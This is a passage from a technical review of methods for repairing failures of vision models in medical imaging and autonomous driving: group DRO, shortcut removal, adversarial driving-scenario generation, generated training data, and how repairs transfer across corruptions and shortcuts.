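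Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made group DRO work by using a strong penalty on large parameters, or ending training early, to keep the network from fitting its training data so closely. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks, none of them medical. Weighted losses may have helped with rare objects in road scenes for a similar reason, since detectors that still make many errors on their training data have losses left for the weights to scale.

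### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group DRO needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, estimate the groups instead:

1. They train an ordinary model on the main classes, such as benign and malignant.
2. Within each class, they cluster the images by the features in the model's second-to-last layer.
3. They train a new model with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups, and keep the version that does best on its worst cluster.

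The table compares this method with ordinary training and with group DRO that uses the true groups. The hair-colour task, in which blond men are rare, is the same kind of test that Yu and colleagues used.

| Test | Ordinary training | Estimated groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, accuracy on the worst group | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions, AUROC without coloured patches | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
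| Skin lesions, AUROC for lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Skin lesions, AUROC overall | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.933 |

The paper's largest gain, 22 points, came from photographs of birds. On skin lesions, the only medical task, the method helped neither weak group and lowered the overall AUROC by 0.03. Using the true groups instead of clusters brought no improvement either, so better clusters would not have helped.

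The distinction between rare and hard cases, which Jiang and colleagues drew for road vehicles, probably explains the result. Sohoni and colleagues expect group DRO to help with a rare group but not with an inherently hard one. Clinicians could not diagnose the biopsied lesions by eye, and these lesions were not especially rare, making up 23% of the benign images.

The overall AUROC fell mostly because the new model lost an advantage that had little to do with cancer, so the drop is less worrying than it looks. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise as benign. The figures imply that the AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.94 on those images and hardly changed on the rest.

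Clustering was more useful for finding the model's weakness than for fixing it. In 70% of the runs, it found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, although nobody had labelled them as such. A clinic that knew about this cluster would know not to trust the overall AUROC of 0.957 for difficult lesions.

### Removing the shortcut

Skin images contain many possible shortcuts. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) lists dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. It also cites an earlier finding that networks did surprisingly well even when large black boxes covered the lesions in their training images. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) trained models to ignore surgical markings and rulers. All the models were almost perfect on images without markings. On images with markings, the ordinary model did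 worse, while the best retrained model kept nearly the same AUC. Rulers lowered the performance of every model.

Developers can also balance the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) did this for fluid around the lungs, using an X-ray dataset in which the patient's sex was linked to the diagnosis. Balancing improved performance by up to 9% on a test set with the original mix of patients. Across three datasets, combining balancing with a training penalty that separates disease features from shortcut features gave the most consistent results. On the X-rays, one penalty used without balancing did worse than ordinary training.

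Foundation models make this kind of removal harder because developers often keep the pretrained network *frozen* and train only a small classifier on its output. These models also still seem to use chest drains as a cue. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) found that such models classified collapsed lungs successfully on images with chest drains but outlined them poorly even on those images, which suggests that they had not learned to detect the edge of the lung.

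Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, correct the classifier's scores and leave the network as it is. Their idea is that a model trained on data where drains and collapsed lungs go together learns a different starting probability for each group. Suppose a share π<sub>*g*</sub> of the training patients in group *g* had a collapsed lung. To convert a score *r* to the score *r*′ that would be right if the share were 50% in both groups, one computes

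$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}$$

If 75% of patients with drains had a collapsed lung, the correction lowers a score of 75% for such a patient to 50%, because having a drain already implied a 75% chance. If only 25% of patients without drains had a collapsed lung, the correction raises the same score to 90% for a patient without a drain. Kina and Petersen estimate the correction for each group from validation data.

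The training sets were built so that 75% of collapsed lungs had a drain and most healthy lungs did not. In the *aligned* test, the collapsed lungs have drains and the healthy ones do not, so the shortcut of looking for a drain gives the right answer. In the *misaligned* test, this pattern is reversed and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The figures are AUROCs before and after the correction.

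| Model | Aligned test | Misaligned test |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained throughout | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen foundation model | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen foundation model | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

Performance improved greatly on the misaligned test but fell on the aligned one. DenseNet ended up performing equally well on both. The correction seems to have gone too far for the foundation models, which now do better when the drain is misleading than when it is helpful.

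Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had learned real signs of disease and that the final classifier was at fault. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) supports this view. It reports that replacing only the final classifier of a chest X-ray network with a set of decision trees gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness among the classifiers tested.

But the correction only shifts one group's scores relative to the other's. It keeps the order of patients within each group, so the model is no better at telling a collapsed lung from a healthy one among patients without drains. The gain comes from making scores more comparable between patients with and without drains, which matters if a hospital uses one alarm threshold for everyone. The hospital could get much the same effect by setting a separate threshold for each group, and in either case someone has to record whether each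 patient has a drain.

The test was also small and artificial. It used 100 images, so each AUROC is based on about 25 collapsed lungs and 25 healthy ones and could easily be off by 0.1. For one of the two datasets, the drain labels came from another classifier, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images it labeled with high confidence.

### Comparisons of many remedies

Studies that test one remedy on one known shortcut report large gains, but broad comparisons have mostly found little or no benefit. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven remedies on two large X-ray collections, with patients grouped by race, sex and age. None, including group DRO, did better for the worst-performing group than simply oversampling the smaller groups.

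Some of the remedies penalised differences in error rates between groups. As the researchers increased the penalty, the differences shrank, but no group's performance improved on any measure without a matching loss on another. Performance fell sharply for every group when the penalty was large enough to equalise the error rates, and a hospital that looked only at the gap between groups would have counted this as a success.

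Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ordinary training with ten remedies in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of ten medical-image datasets that include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of skin. They trained more than 7,000 models. No remedy was significantly better than ordinary training for the worst group, for the gap between groups or for patients overall. The highest-ranked remedy, SWAD, averages the network's parameters over many points in training and does not use group labels.

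A simpler change, to how the final model is selected, did make a difference. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead considered only the versions where no group could gain without another losing, and kept the one with the best result for the worst-performing group. That group did significantly better, and overall performance was not significantly lower. This takes almost no extra effort, but the validation data must include enough patients from the worst-performing group to measure its performance reliably.

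More recent comparisons have produced similar results. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialised methods across seven datasets. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on chest X-rays and found no significant difference in how much performance varied between subgroups. One strategy, which altered the images to disguise patients' attributes, ranked last on performance in the worst-performing subgroup.

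A better foundation model does not necessarily narrow performance gaps between groups. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained three kinds of classifier on the frozen network Rad-DINO. The classifier with the best overall performance did not consistently have smaller gaps. The network's early layers contained the least information about race, yet classifiers that used them had the largest gaps. This is evidence against the idea that a model will perform equally well across groups if developers remove the information that distinguishes them.

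Zong and colleagues suggest that the broad comparisons look so different from the drain experiments because each remedy addresses one cause, while real datasets mix several. Oversampling, for instance, helps if a group is too small but not if its labels are wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) adds that the groups may be badly chosen. The same methods did much better than ordinary training with some groupings and much worse with others. Balancing training data by age may not help a model that misses collapsed lungs when no drain is present.

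The size of the gains also depends on the test. Kina and Petersen's misaligned test contains only cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so both the failure and the improvement look larger than they would in an ordinary hospital population, where the same remedy would change fewer diagnoses. The drain experiments are good evidence that a remedy can work when it matches the cause of the failure, while the broad comparisons show that remedies chosen without identifying the cause rarely work.

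### Wrong labels as another explanation

Some of the apparent weakness may come from errors in the labels. Suppose a model is always right, but 10% of the "disease" labels for older patients are wrong, compared with 2% for younger ones. The model will seem to find 90% of disease in older patients and 98% in younger ones. If experts correct the labels, the gap disappears without any change to the model.

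Zhang and colleagues found substantial errors in their labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labelled as showing no abnormality and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on the oldest patients, so wrong labels may account for part of the difference in performance between age groups. However, older patients often have several diseases at once, which makes their X-rays harder both to read and to label.

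Noisy test labels can also hide the effect of a change. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020) added wrong labels to three sets of chest X-rays. In the set whose diagnoses a radiologist had confirmed with CT scans, performance fell significantly once 2% of the labels were wrong. In the other two sets, which were public, it did not fall significantly even at 16%. Physicians who checked samples of the public sets judged only 65% to 80% of the labels correct, so the added errors may have made little difference.

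Group DRO is especially vulnerable to wrong labels. If a group has many of them, the group's loss stays high, and the algorithm keeps giving it more weight. The network can then reduce the loss only by memorising the errors.

A repair may work partly because it comes with better labels. Expert radiologists verified every collapsed lung in the training data for Rueckel and colleagues' later prototype, whereas software produced about half of the earlier prototype's positive labels. Better labels explain Saab and colleagues' results less well, because in their set-up an image counts as positive whenever it contains an outlined abnormality, so the yes-or-no label is always consistent with the outline.

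Developers can separate the two effects by testing both the old and the new model on *adjudicated* labels, which several experts have reviewed and settled. Some public data already allow this. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2022) uses 30,000 chest X-rays that were originally labelled by software and later reassessed by a board of radiologists for signs of pneumonia. If the old model scores higher on the weak group with the adjudicated labels than with the original ones, that part of the gap came from the labels. Any further gain from the new model on the adjudicated labels is the effect of the repair, including any benefit from cleaner training data.

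Adjudication works worst on the cases that matter most here, because experts often disagree about them. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (2021) cites a study in which radiologists' agreement on chest X-rays ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the disease, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It warns that a majority vote can miss difficult but critical findings. If only one of three radiologists notices a small collapsed lung, the patient is labeled healthy, and a model that correctly detects the collapse is scored as wrong.

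## Experiments with simulated and generated cases

A simulated collision comes with correct labels, because the software that draws the scene records where every vehicle and pedestrian is. Developers who create rare cases this way therefore avoid many of the labelling errors that affect hospital data, and they don't have to wait years for an event to happen. Some events are also too dangerous to stage, so Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *SDAC*, built crash and pre-crash scenes in a simulator to test detectors. In one example, a network trained on data without buses labels an overturned white bus as part of the buildings in the background.

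Developers manufacture cases in three ways:

- They alter a recorded scene, keeping the real road but changing what another vehicle does.
- They search a simulator for behaviour by other vehicles that makes the car crash.
- They generate images or video with a model trained on real recordings.

Simulating new behaviour mainly helps with path planning. Generated images can also show objects that a detector has rarely seen, or a disease in a type of patient missing from the training data.

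### Making recorded traffic more dangerous

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, altered 500 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public data. Their method keeps the first second of each scene and rewrites the other eight:

1. A traffic-forecasting model proposes 32 paths for one opposing vehicle and gives each a probability.
2. The software compares these with the paths that the driving model took on its last five attempts at the scene.
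3. It gives opponent path *i* the score

$$S_i = p_i\sum_j q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

4. The driving model trains against the path with the highest score, and its new attempt informs the next attack.

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the opponent's path *i* and *q<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of the driving model's path *j*. The two paths collide after *k<sub>ij</sub>* time steps, and a pair that never collides adds nothing. The constant α is 0.99, so later collisions count slightly less.

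Suppose the opponent has a 2% chance of cutting in, which would make it collide with the car on four of the five recent paths, and a 0.1% chance of swerving head-on into the car, which would cause a collision on all five. If the five paths are equally likely and the discount for later collisions is ignored, cutting in scores 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 and swerving scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The software chooses the cut-in because it is both dangerous and fairly plausible.

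Zhang and colleagues trained driving models on 400 of the scenes and tested them on the other 100. They compared their method with attacks written as fixed rules and with attacks generated once, before training.

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, altered traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
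| Attacks generated once | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Crashes fell by about a third in both recorded traffic and the altered test scenes. The results on recorded traffic are more convincing, because the altered scenes came from the same method as the training attacks. Training on rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but it made the model so cautious that it covered less of its route.

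A model that crashes in 13% of nine-second scenes is far from roadworthy, so the experiment is more useful for judging the training method than the car. Some of these crashes might not happen if the recorded vehicles could brake. The attackers were all vehicles, with no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Searching a simulator for crashes

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) starts from ordinary traffic in the CARLA simulator and changes the other vehicles' steering and acceleration step by step. It uses gradients from a simple equation of vehicle motion to find which small changes would bring the nearest vehicle closer to the self-driving car. It penalizes changes that make the other vehicles hit one another or leave the road. The search caused a crash in 82.5% of starting scenes, compared with 68.3% for the best method that did not use gradients.

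A driving model learns little from training on an unavoidable crash, so Hanselmann and colleagues kept only scenes in which a rule-based expert, which had information the model lacked, could find a safe path. This removed about a fifth of the scenes. They then trained the model further to imitate the expert in the remaining scenes, and held out 20% of about 300 scenes for testing.

| Further training | Crashes, held-out KING scenes | Crashes, hand-made junction scenes |
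|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| KING scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

Further training on ordinary driving produced 43 of the 71 points of improvement on the held-out KING scenes. The attackers' paths are fixed once the search ends, so a model can avoid some of the crashes just by driving a little differently.

The junction scenes are better evidence of transfer. Engineers designed them by hand in a simulated town that supplied no KING scenes for training. Training on ordinary scenes alone did not reduce crashes there, but training on a mixture of ordinary and KING scenes reduced them from about 14 to 7 on 82 routes. However, the experiment used only one simulator, and the model received the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. The results therefore show better planning, but the experiment did not test whether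 the car would have detected the danger.

### Attacks the car has not met

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests whether training against one attacker helps against others. Its method, ADV-0, searches for traffic that lowers the driving model's total reward, which covers progress and staying on the road as well as crashes. As the model improves, the attacker learns to favor the paths that now lower that reward the most. The table gives crash rates averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms.

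| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Heuristic attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0 training reduced crashes by 23% on its own attacks and by 22% to 30% on the other three kinds. If the models had only learned to handle one kind of attack, the reduction should have been largest on that kind. CAT training produced much the same pattern with smaller reductions. The attacks probably exploit shared weaknesses, such as leaving too little room, which would fit the prediction that fixing one failure helps with others that have the same cause. However, all the attacks ran in the same simulator, on scenes from the same Waymo dataset.

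Training a driving model against the worst attack every time produced a weaker model than training it against bad attacks chosen with some randomness. The paper suggests that a very aggressive attacker overwhelms the model early in training.

The paper also tested the models in a simulator on rare scenes from real Waymo logs, including ones with hard braking or less than 0.4 seconds to a collision. When other traffic could react, near misses occurred in 63% of scenes after ADV-0 training, 83% after CAT training and 90% after training on recorded traffic alone. Near misses exclude collisions, so the rate could fall because a model crashes more. But the average shortest time to collision also rose, from 0.59 seconds after training on recorded traffic alone to 0.99 seconds after ADV-0 training, which makes that explanation less likely.

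### Learning from critical moments only

Uneventful driving can obscure the useful training signal, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. In the 2023 paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues deleted every moment without a near-term risk of a crash and joined the remaining moments together, so that the reward at the end of a drive passes directly back to the critical decisions. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of time steps. Reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress, while the version trained on critical moments learned to cause crashes.

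What Feng and colleagues trained was the surrounding traffic, and its purpose was to test a car. CAT, KING and ADV-0 use their attacks to improve the driving model, but Feng and colleagues left that for later work. Their aim was to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic without waiting for ordinary traffic to produce the crashes. If *n* test drives contain dangerous manoeuvres more often than real traffic does, each crash has to count for less:

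$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *I<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if drive *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of that drive's traffic under ordinary conditions, and *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is its probability in the test. Suppose a certain cut-in has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the test. If everything else is equally likely in both, a crash after that cut-in counts as one thousandth of a crash.

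On a simulated two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues' method gave the same crash rate as testing in ordinary traffic but needed about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. They also tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two closed tracks, and needed 156 drives on one and 117 on the other.

Such a test could make it much easier to show that a repair worked, since proving a low crash rate on public roads takes millions of miles. But the estimate depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will include only half of the crashes that cut-ins cause. The test covers vehicles and road layouts but not weather. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) proposes concentrating on critical moments when training the driving model itself.

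### Generating a truck loaded with trees

A truck carrying large trees can look like a moving hedge from behind, because the branches hide almost all of its body. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found fewer than five video clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. To make more clips, they used a *world model*, a network that generates what a car's sensors would record as a scene unfolds.

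The network learns by removing noise. During training, it receives a mixture of a real recording *x*<sub>0</sub> (in compressed form) and random noise ε:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,x_0$$

The network has to predict the difference *x*<sub>0</sub> − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the recording. If one number in the recording is 0.9 and the noise is −0.3, the mixture halfway between them, at *t* = 0.5, is 0.3, and the correct direction is 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining half gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9. To generate a new scene, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in several steps.

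It also receives instructions about the scene, including a three-dimensional box, a category, a reference picture and a written description for each object. A developer can therefore ask for a particular truck in a particular place and get matching video from several cameras, together with lidar data.

Cheng and colleagues found that training on general driving data did not guarantee control over rare objects, so they adapted the network with the few real clips they had. Half of the training samples showed the tree trucks and half showed ordinary driving. To limit forgetting, they left the original network unchanged and trained a small set of additional parameters for a few hundred steps.

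They then generated 500 ten-second clips and added them to 50,000 real ones. The table compares detectors trained with and without the generated clips.

| Training data | Tree trucks found | Average precision, regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, with 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

In the tree-truck test, the number of labelled boxes the detector found rose from one to 69 out of 99, and its ordinary performance did not suffer. But Cheng and colleagues do not say where the boxes come from, or whether they are separate from the clips used to adapt the generator. At ten frames a second, a single ten-second clip has 100 frames, so 99 boxes could show very few trucks. If the same trucks were also used to adapt the generator, the detector may partly have memorised them.

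The experiment also lacks a comparison detector trained on the few real clips, repeated as often as the generated ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the variety of the generated clips helped beyond simply showing the detector a tree truck. Cheng and colleagues also did not test trucks with other unusual loads, such as hay, so it is unknown whether the fix works for those too.

### What a generator knows about a rare case

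A generator used to create edge cases learns from data in which those cases are missing. If nobody has recorded a truck carrying trees, a network trained on the same recordings is unlikely to learn that branches hide the brake lights. It may generate an ordinary truck with some leaves on top. A detector trained on such images could then learn to find those trucks and still miss real ones carrying trees.

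Cheng and colleagues needed a few real clips, which supports this objection. They also offer a way around it for cases that someone can depict. In one demonstration, they edited a single camera image to replace a bus with a tree truck, and the network continued the scene from the edited image. They did not train a detector on the resulting video, so the demonstration shows only that the video looks plausible.

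Generated objects also don't always match the request. A vision-language model judged that objects in M4World's video matched their reference pictures 62.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for real video. The label on a generated clip describes what the developer requested, so it may not match what the network produced. A conventional simulator avoids this labelling problem, but someone must first build a model of the object.

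Waymo simulates driving scenes with a model trained on much more than driving. The company says its world model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera and lidar data. According to Waymo, this broader training lets it simulate events that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado. Training a network on many videos of tornadoes probably does give it useful information about them. But Waymo's account describes what the model can generate, which does not show how much safer the cars become after training on the generated scenes.

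### Generated medical images

Medical researchers use the same kind of generator to make scans of patients who are rare in their data. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from real images using labels for the disease and, if available, the patient's age, sex or hospital. A developer can then request scans of, for example, a collapsed lung in a woman over 80, and generate as many as needed.

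Many such models make the requested features stronger by comparing two predictions, one with the labels and one without:

$$v=v_{\text{none}}+w\,(v_{\text{label}}-v_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose the network would brighten a patch of lung by 0.1 without a label and by 0.3 with the label "pneumonia". It brightens the patch by 0.3 when *w* = 1 and by 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7 when *w* = 3. A high *w* makes the disease easier to recognise, but it tends to produce textbook examples, which are of little use to a hospital whose model misses subtle ones. In driving, Cheng and colleagues found that this technique often oversaturated images and shifted distances in the lidar data, so they used another method for lidar.

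In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on both real and generated images of tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin. Adding the generated images improved accuracy for all three image types. It also improved accuracy for underrepresented groups, especially on data from outside the training distribution. The classifiers were tested on real images, so they had learned more than the generator's style.

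A generator can help a classifier in two ways without information beyond its training data, so these results don't necessarily contradict the objection that it has no information about what that data lacks. It can combine features it has learned separately, such as the signs of a disease and the appearance of older patients' lungs. It can also learn from unlabelled scans, which most hospitals have in far greater numbers than labelled ones. Both could help a classifier at another hospital, where familiar diseases appear with new combinations of features.

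Combining features fails when a disease looks different in the missing group. A generator with only five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma must infer the rest from scans of men, and the data don't show where this is wrong. A generator can also copy a shortcut. If it were trained mainly on treated patients and prompted only with "collapsed lung", it would mostly produce images of lungs with chest drains, and adding those images would strengthen the association that developers want to break. To request lungs without drains, developers first need drain labels and enough untreated patients to train the generator.

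Simple oversampling is also hard to beat, as it was in the earlier comparison of seven remedies on chest X-rays. A hospital considering generated scans of untreated patients could train one classifier with those scans and another with the same number of repeated real scans of such patients. It should then test both on real untreated patients whose scans were not used to train the classifiers or the generator. If the two classifiers do equally well, the generated scans were no more useful than repeated real ones.

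## Whether repairs carry over to other failures, cities and hospitals

A repair transfers if training a network to handle one kind of image damage also makes it better at handling other kinds. Researchers can test this most cleanly on photographs they have damaged on purpose, because they choose which kinds of damage appear in training and which appear only in the test. The damage imitates flaws found in ordinary camera and scanner images, such as sensor noise, blur and fog.

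### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network from scratch on one kind of distortion, and it consistently did better than people on that kind. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did barely better than guessing on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

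Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped. Two more networks were trained on eight kinds of image, with one kind of noise left out. They did well on all eight, but on the missing noise they were right only 11% to 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, had more success with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an amount drawn from a bell curve. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding noise to half of each batch. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Across the three groups other than noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%,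 and accuracy on clean photographs barely changed.

The published averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions, which the repair targeted, rose from about 27% to about 59%. The repair thus added about 32 points on noise, compared with 5 points on the other corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiment used far stronger noise. In their own tests, the noise level made a large difference, and one well-chosen level transferred better than a mixture of several. But they also started with a trained network and kept clean images in every batch, so noise strength may not be the whole explanation.

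Training on some kinds of difficult images makes other failures worse. Rusak and colleagues tested a network trained on *adversarial examples*, images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. Its accuracy in the groups without noise was 32.0%, ten percentage points below an ordinary network's. Adversarial training particularly reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast, both of which matter for driving.

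### Similarity as a predictor of transfer

These results fit together if a repair helps with failures that resemble the training examples. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned that idea into a measurement. They describe each alteration *t* by *f*(*t*), the average change it causes in a network's features. The distance between a training scheme *A* and a corruption *C* is then

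$$d(A,C)=\min_{a\in A}\bigl\lVert f(a)-\bar f_C\bigr\rVert$$

Here *a* is one of the alterations sampled from the scheme, and the last term is the average of *f* over versions of the corruption. Suppose there are two features and the corruption lies at (4, 0). A scheme produces three alterations, at (4, 1), (−4, 0) and (0, −1). Their average, (0, 0), is four units from the corruption, but the nearest alteration, (4, 1), is one unit from it, so the distance is 1.

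The minimum makes sense because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise (salt-and-pepper noise) with motion blur in the training images, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

They then trained a network on each of 512 schemes, one for every combination of nine basic alterations, and tested it on 15 corruptions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance between the scheme and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Some of the similarities are easy to miss. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks motion-blurred. Networks trained on such images did better on motion blur than networks trained on colour changes, even though no training image had been blurred.

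A developer who excludes motion blur from the training images can therefore still get a misleadingly high score on a motion-blur test. To avoid this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on the new set as on the old one (57.7% and 58.1%). The table shows how many points several training methods took off the error rate on each set.

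| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise, from Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix, which combines common image alterations | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which alters images through another network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The noise patches kept one eighth of their benefit on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept three fifths. On ImageNet-C alone, the two would have ranked as equals. The new corruptions were not simply harder, since three of five robust models that did not depend mainly on altered images made fewer errors on the new set than on the old one.

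Broad methods did better here because a wide range of alterations is more likely to include something close to a new corruption. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes training on altered images as a dominant way to achieve this kind of robustness, so the warning about similar tests still applies. However, the distance predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness and, for one method, in fog. It also covers only changes in how an image looks, not changes in the objects it shows.

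### When one repair makes another failure worse

A model that relies on two shortcuts can come to rely more on one when developers remove the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this effect after the arcade game in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Their UrbanCars dataset tests whether a model can tell city cars, such as saloons, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car appears against a city or country background, beside another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. Both match in about 90% of images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

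Li and colleagues found that methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased it on the other. Alavi (2026) reports an example on the same dataset in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the images that a first model got wrong, closed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds, but accuracy on cars with a misleading object fell to 16.4 points below accuracy on the usual mix. Hard-example mining works on much the same principle, so a data engine could produce the same result.

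Alavi explains the effect with a simple model that adds up evidence. Suppose a chest X-ray model gives 2 points for real signs of a collapsed lung, 6 for a chest drain and 3 for a marker that staff put on bedside X-rays. If the drain or the marker is missing, the model subtracts the same number. It reports a collapsed lung when the total is above zero. The table shows the totals for four patients, all with a collapsed lung (the numbers are invented).

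| Patient | Before the repair | After removing the drain shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, bedside marker | 11 | 5 |
| Drain, no marker | 5 | −1 |
| No drain, bedside marker | −1 | 5 |
| No drain, no marker | −7 | −1 |

The repair lets the model find the third patient, but the model now misses the second, whose drain had outweighed the missing marker. The lowest total still rises, from −7 to −1. Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy for the worst group, although it can for other groups. Removing only some of the shortcuts can also be enough. If the marker were worth only 1 point, removing the drain shortcut would let the model find all four patients.

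The same pattern appeared in real photographs. Alavi pasted pictures of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some of them, so that both the scene and the watermark usually indicated the type of bird. Making the background uninformative lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Making the watermark uninformative lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the first change and to 85.8% with the second, and reached 98.2% when Alavi dealt with both shortcuts.

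A larger experiment used photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. When Alavi removed four of them, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four misled the model. This is strong evidence against the idea that repairs carry over automatically, but the experiment made carryover difficult. The shortcuts were independent by design, so no repair could remove a common cause, and the animals themselves gave the network a fairly weak signal. Alavi also discloses that AI tools helped to draft the proofs and implement the experiments, which is a reason to replicate the work.

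The eight shortcuts also made one another harder to detect. Changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still favored the original answer. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's scores found all eight. A hospital that digitally erases chest drains to check for a shortcut should therefore compare the model's scores before and after, as well as its diagnoses.

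Repairs with edited images carry a further risk, because an edit can change the object along with the background. Alavi replaced the bird with one of the wrong type in 5% of the edited images and kept the old label. When the edits addressed only the background shortcut, accuracy for the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Removing both shortcuts made the model more tolerant of such mistakes. Developers who generate scans or road scenes have to check for the same error.

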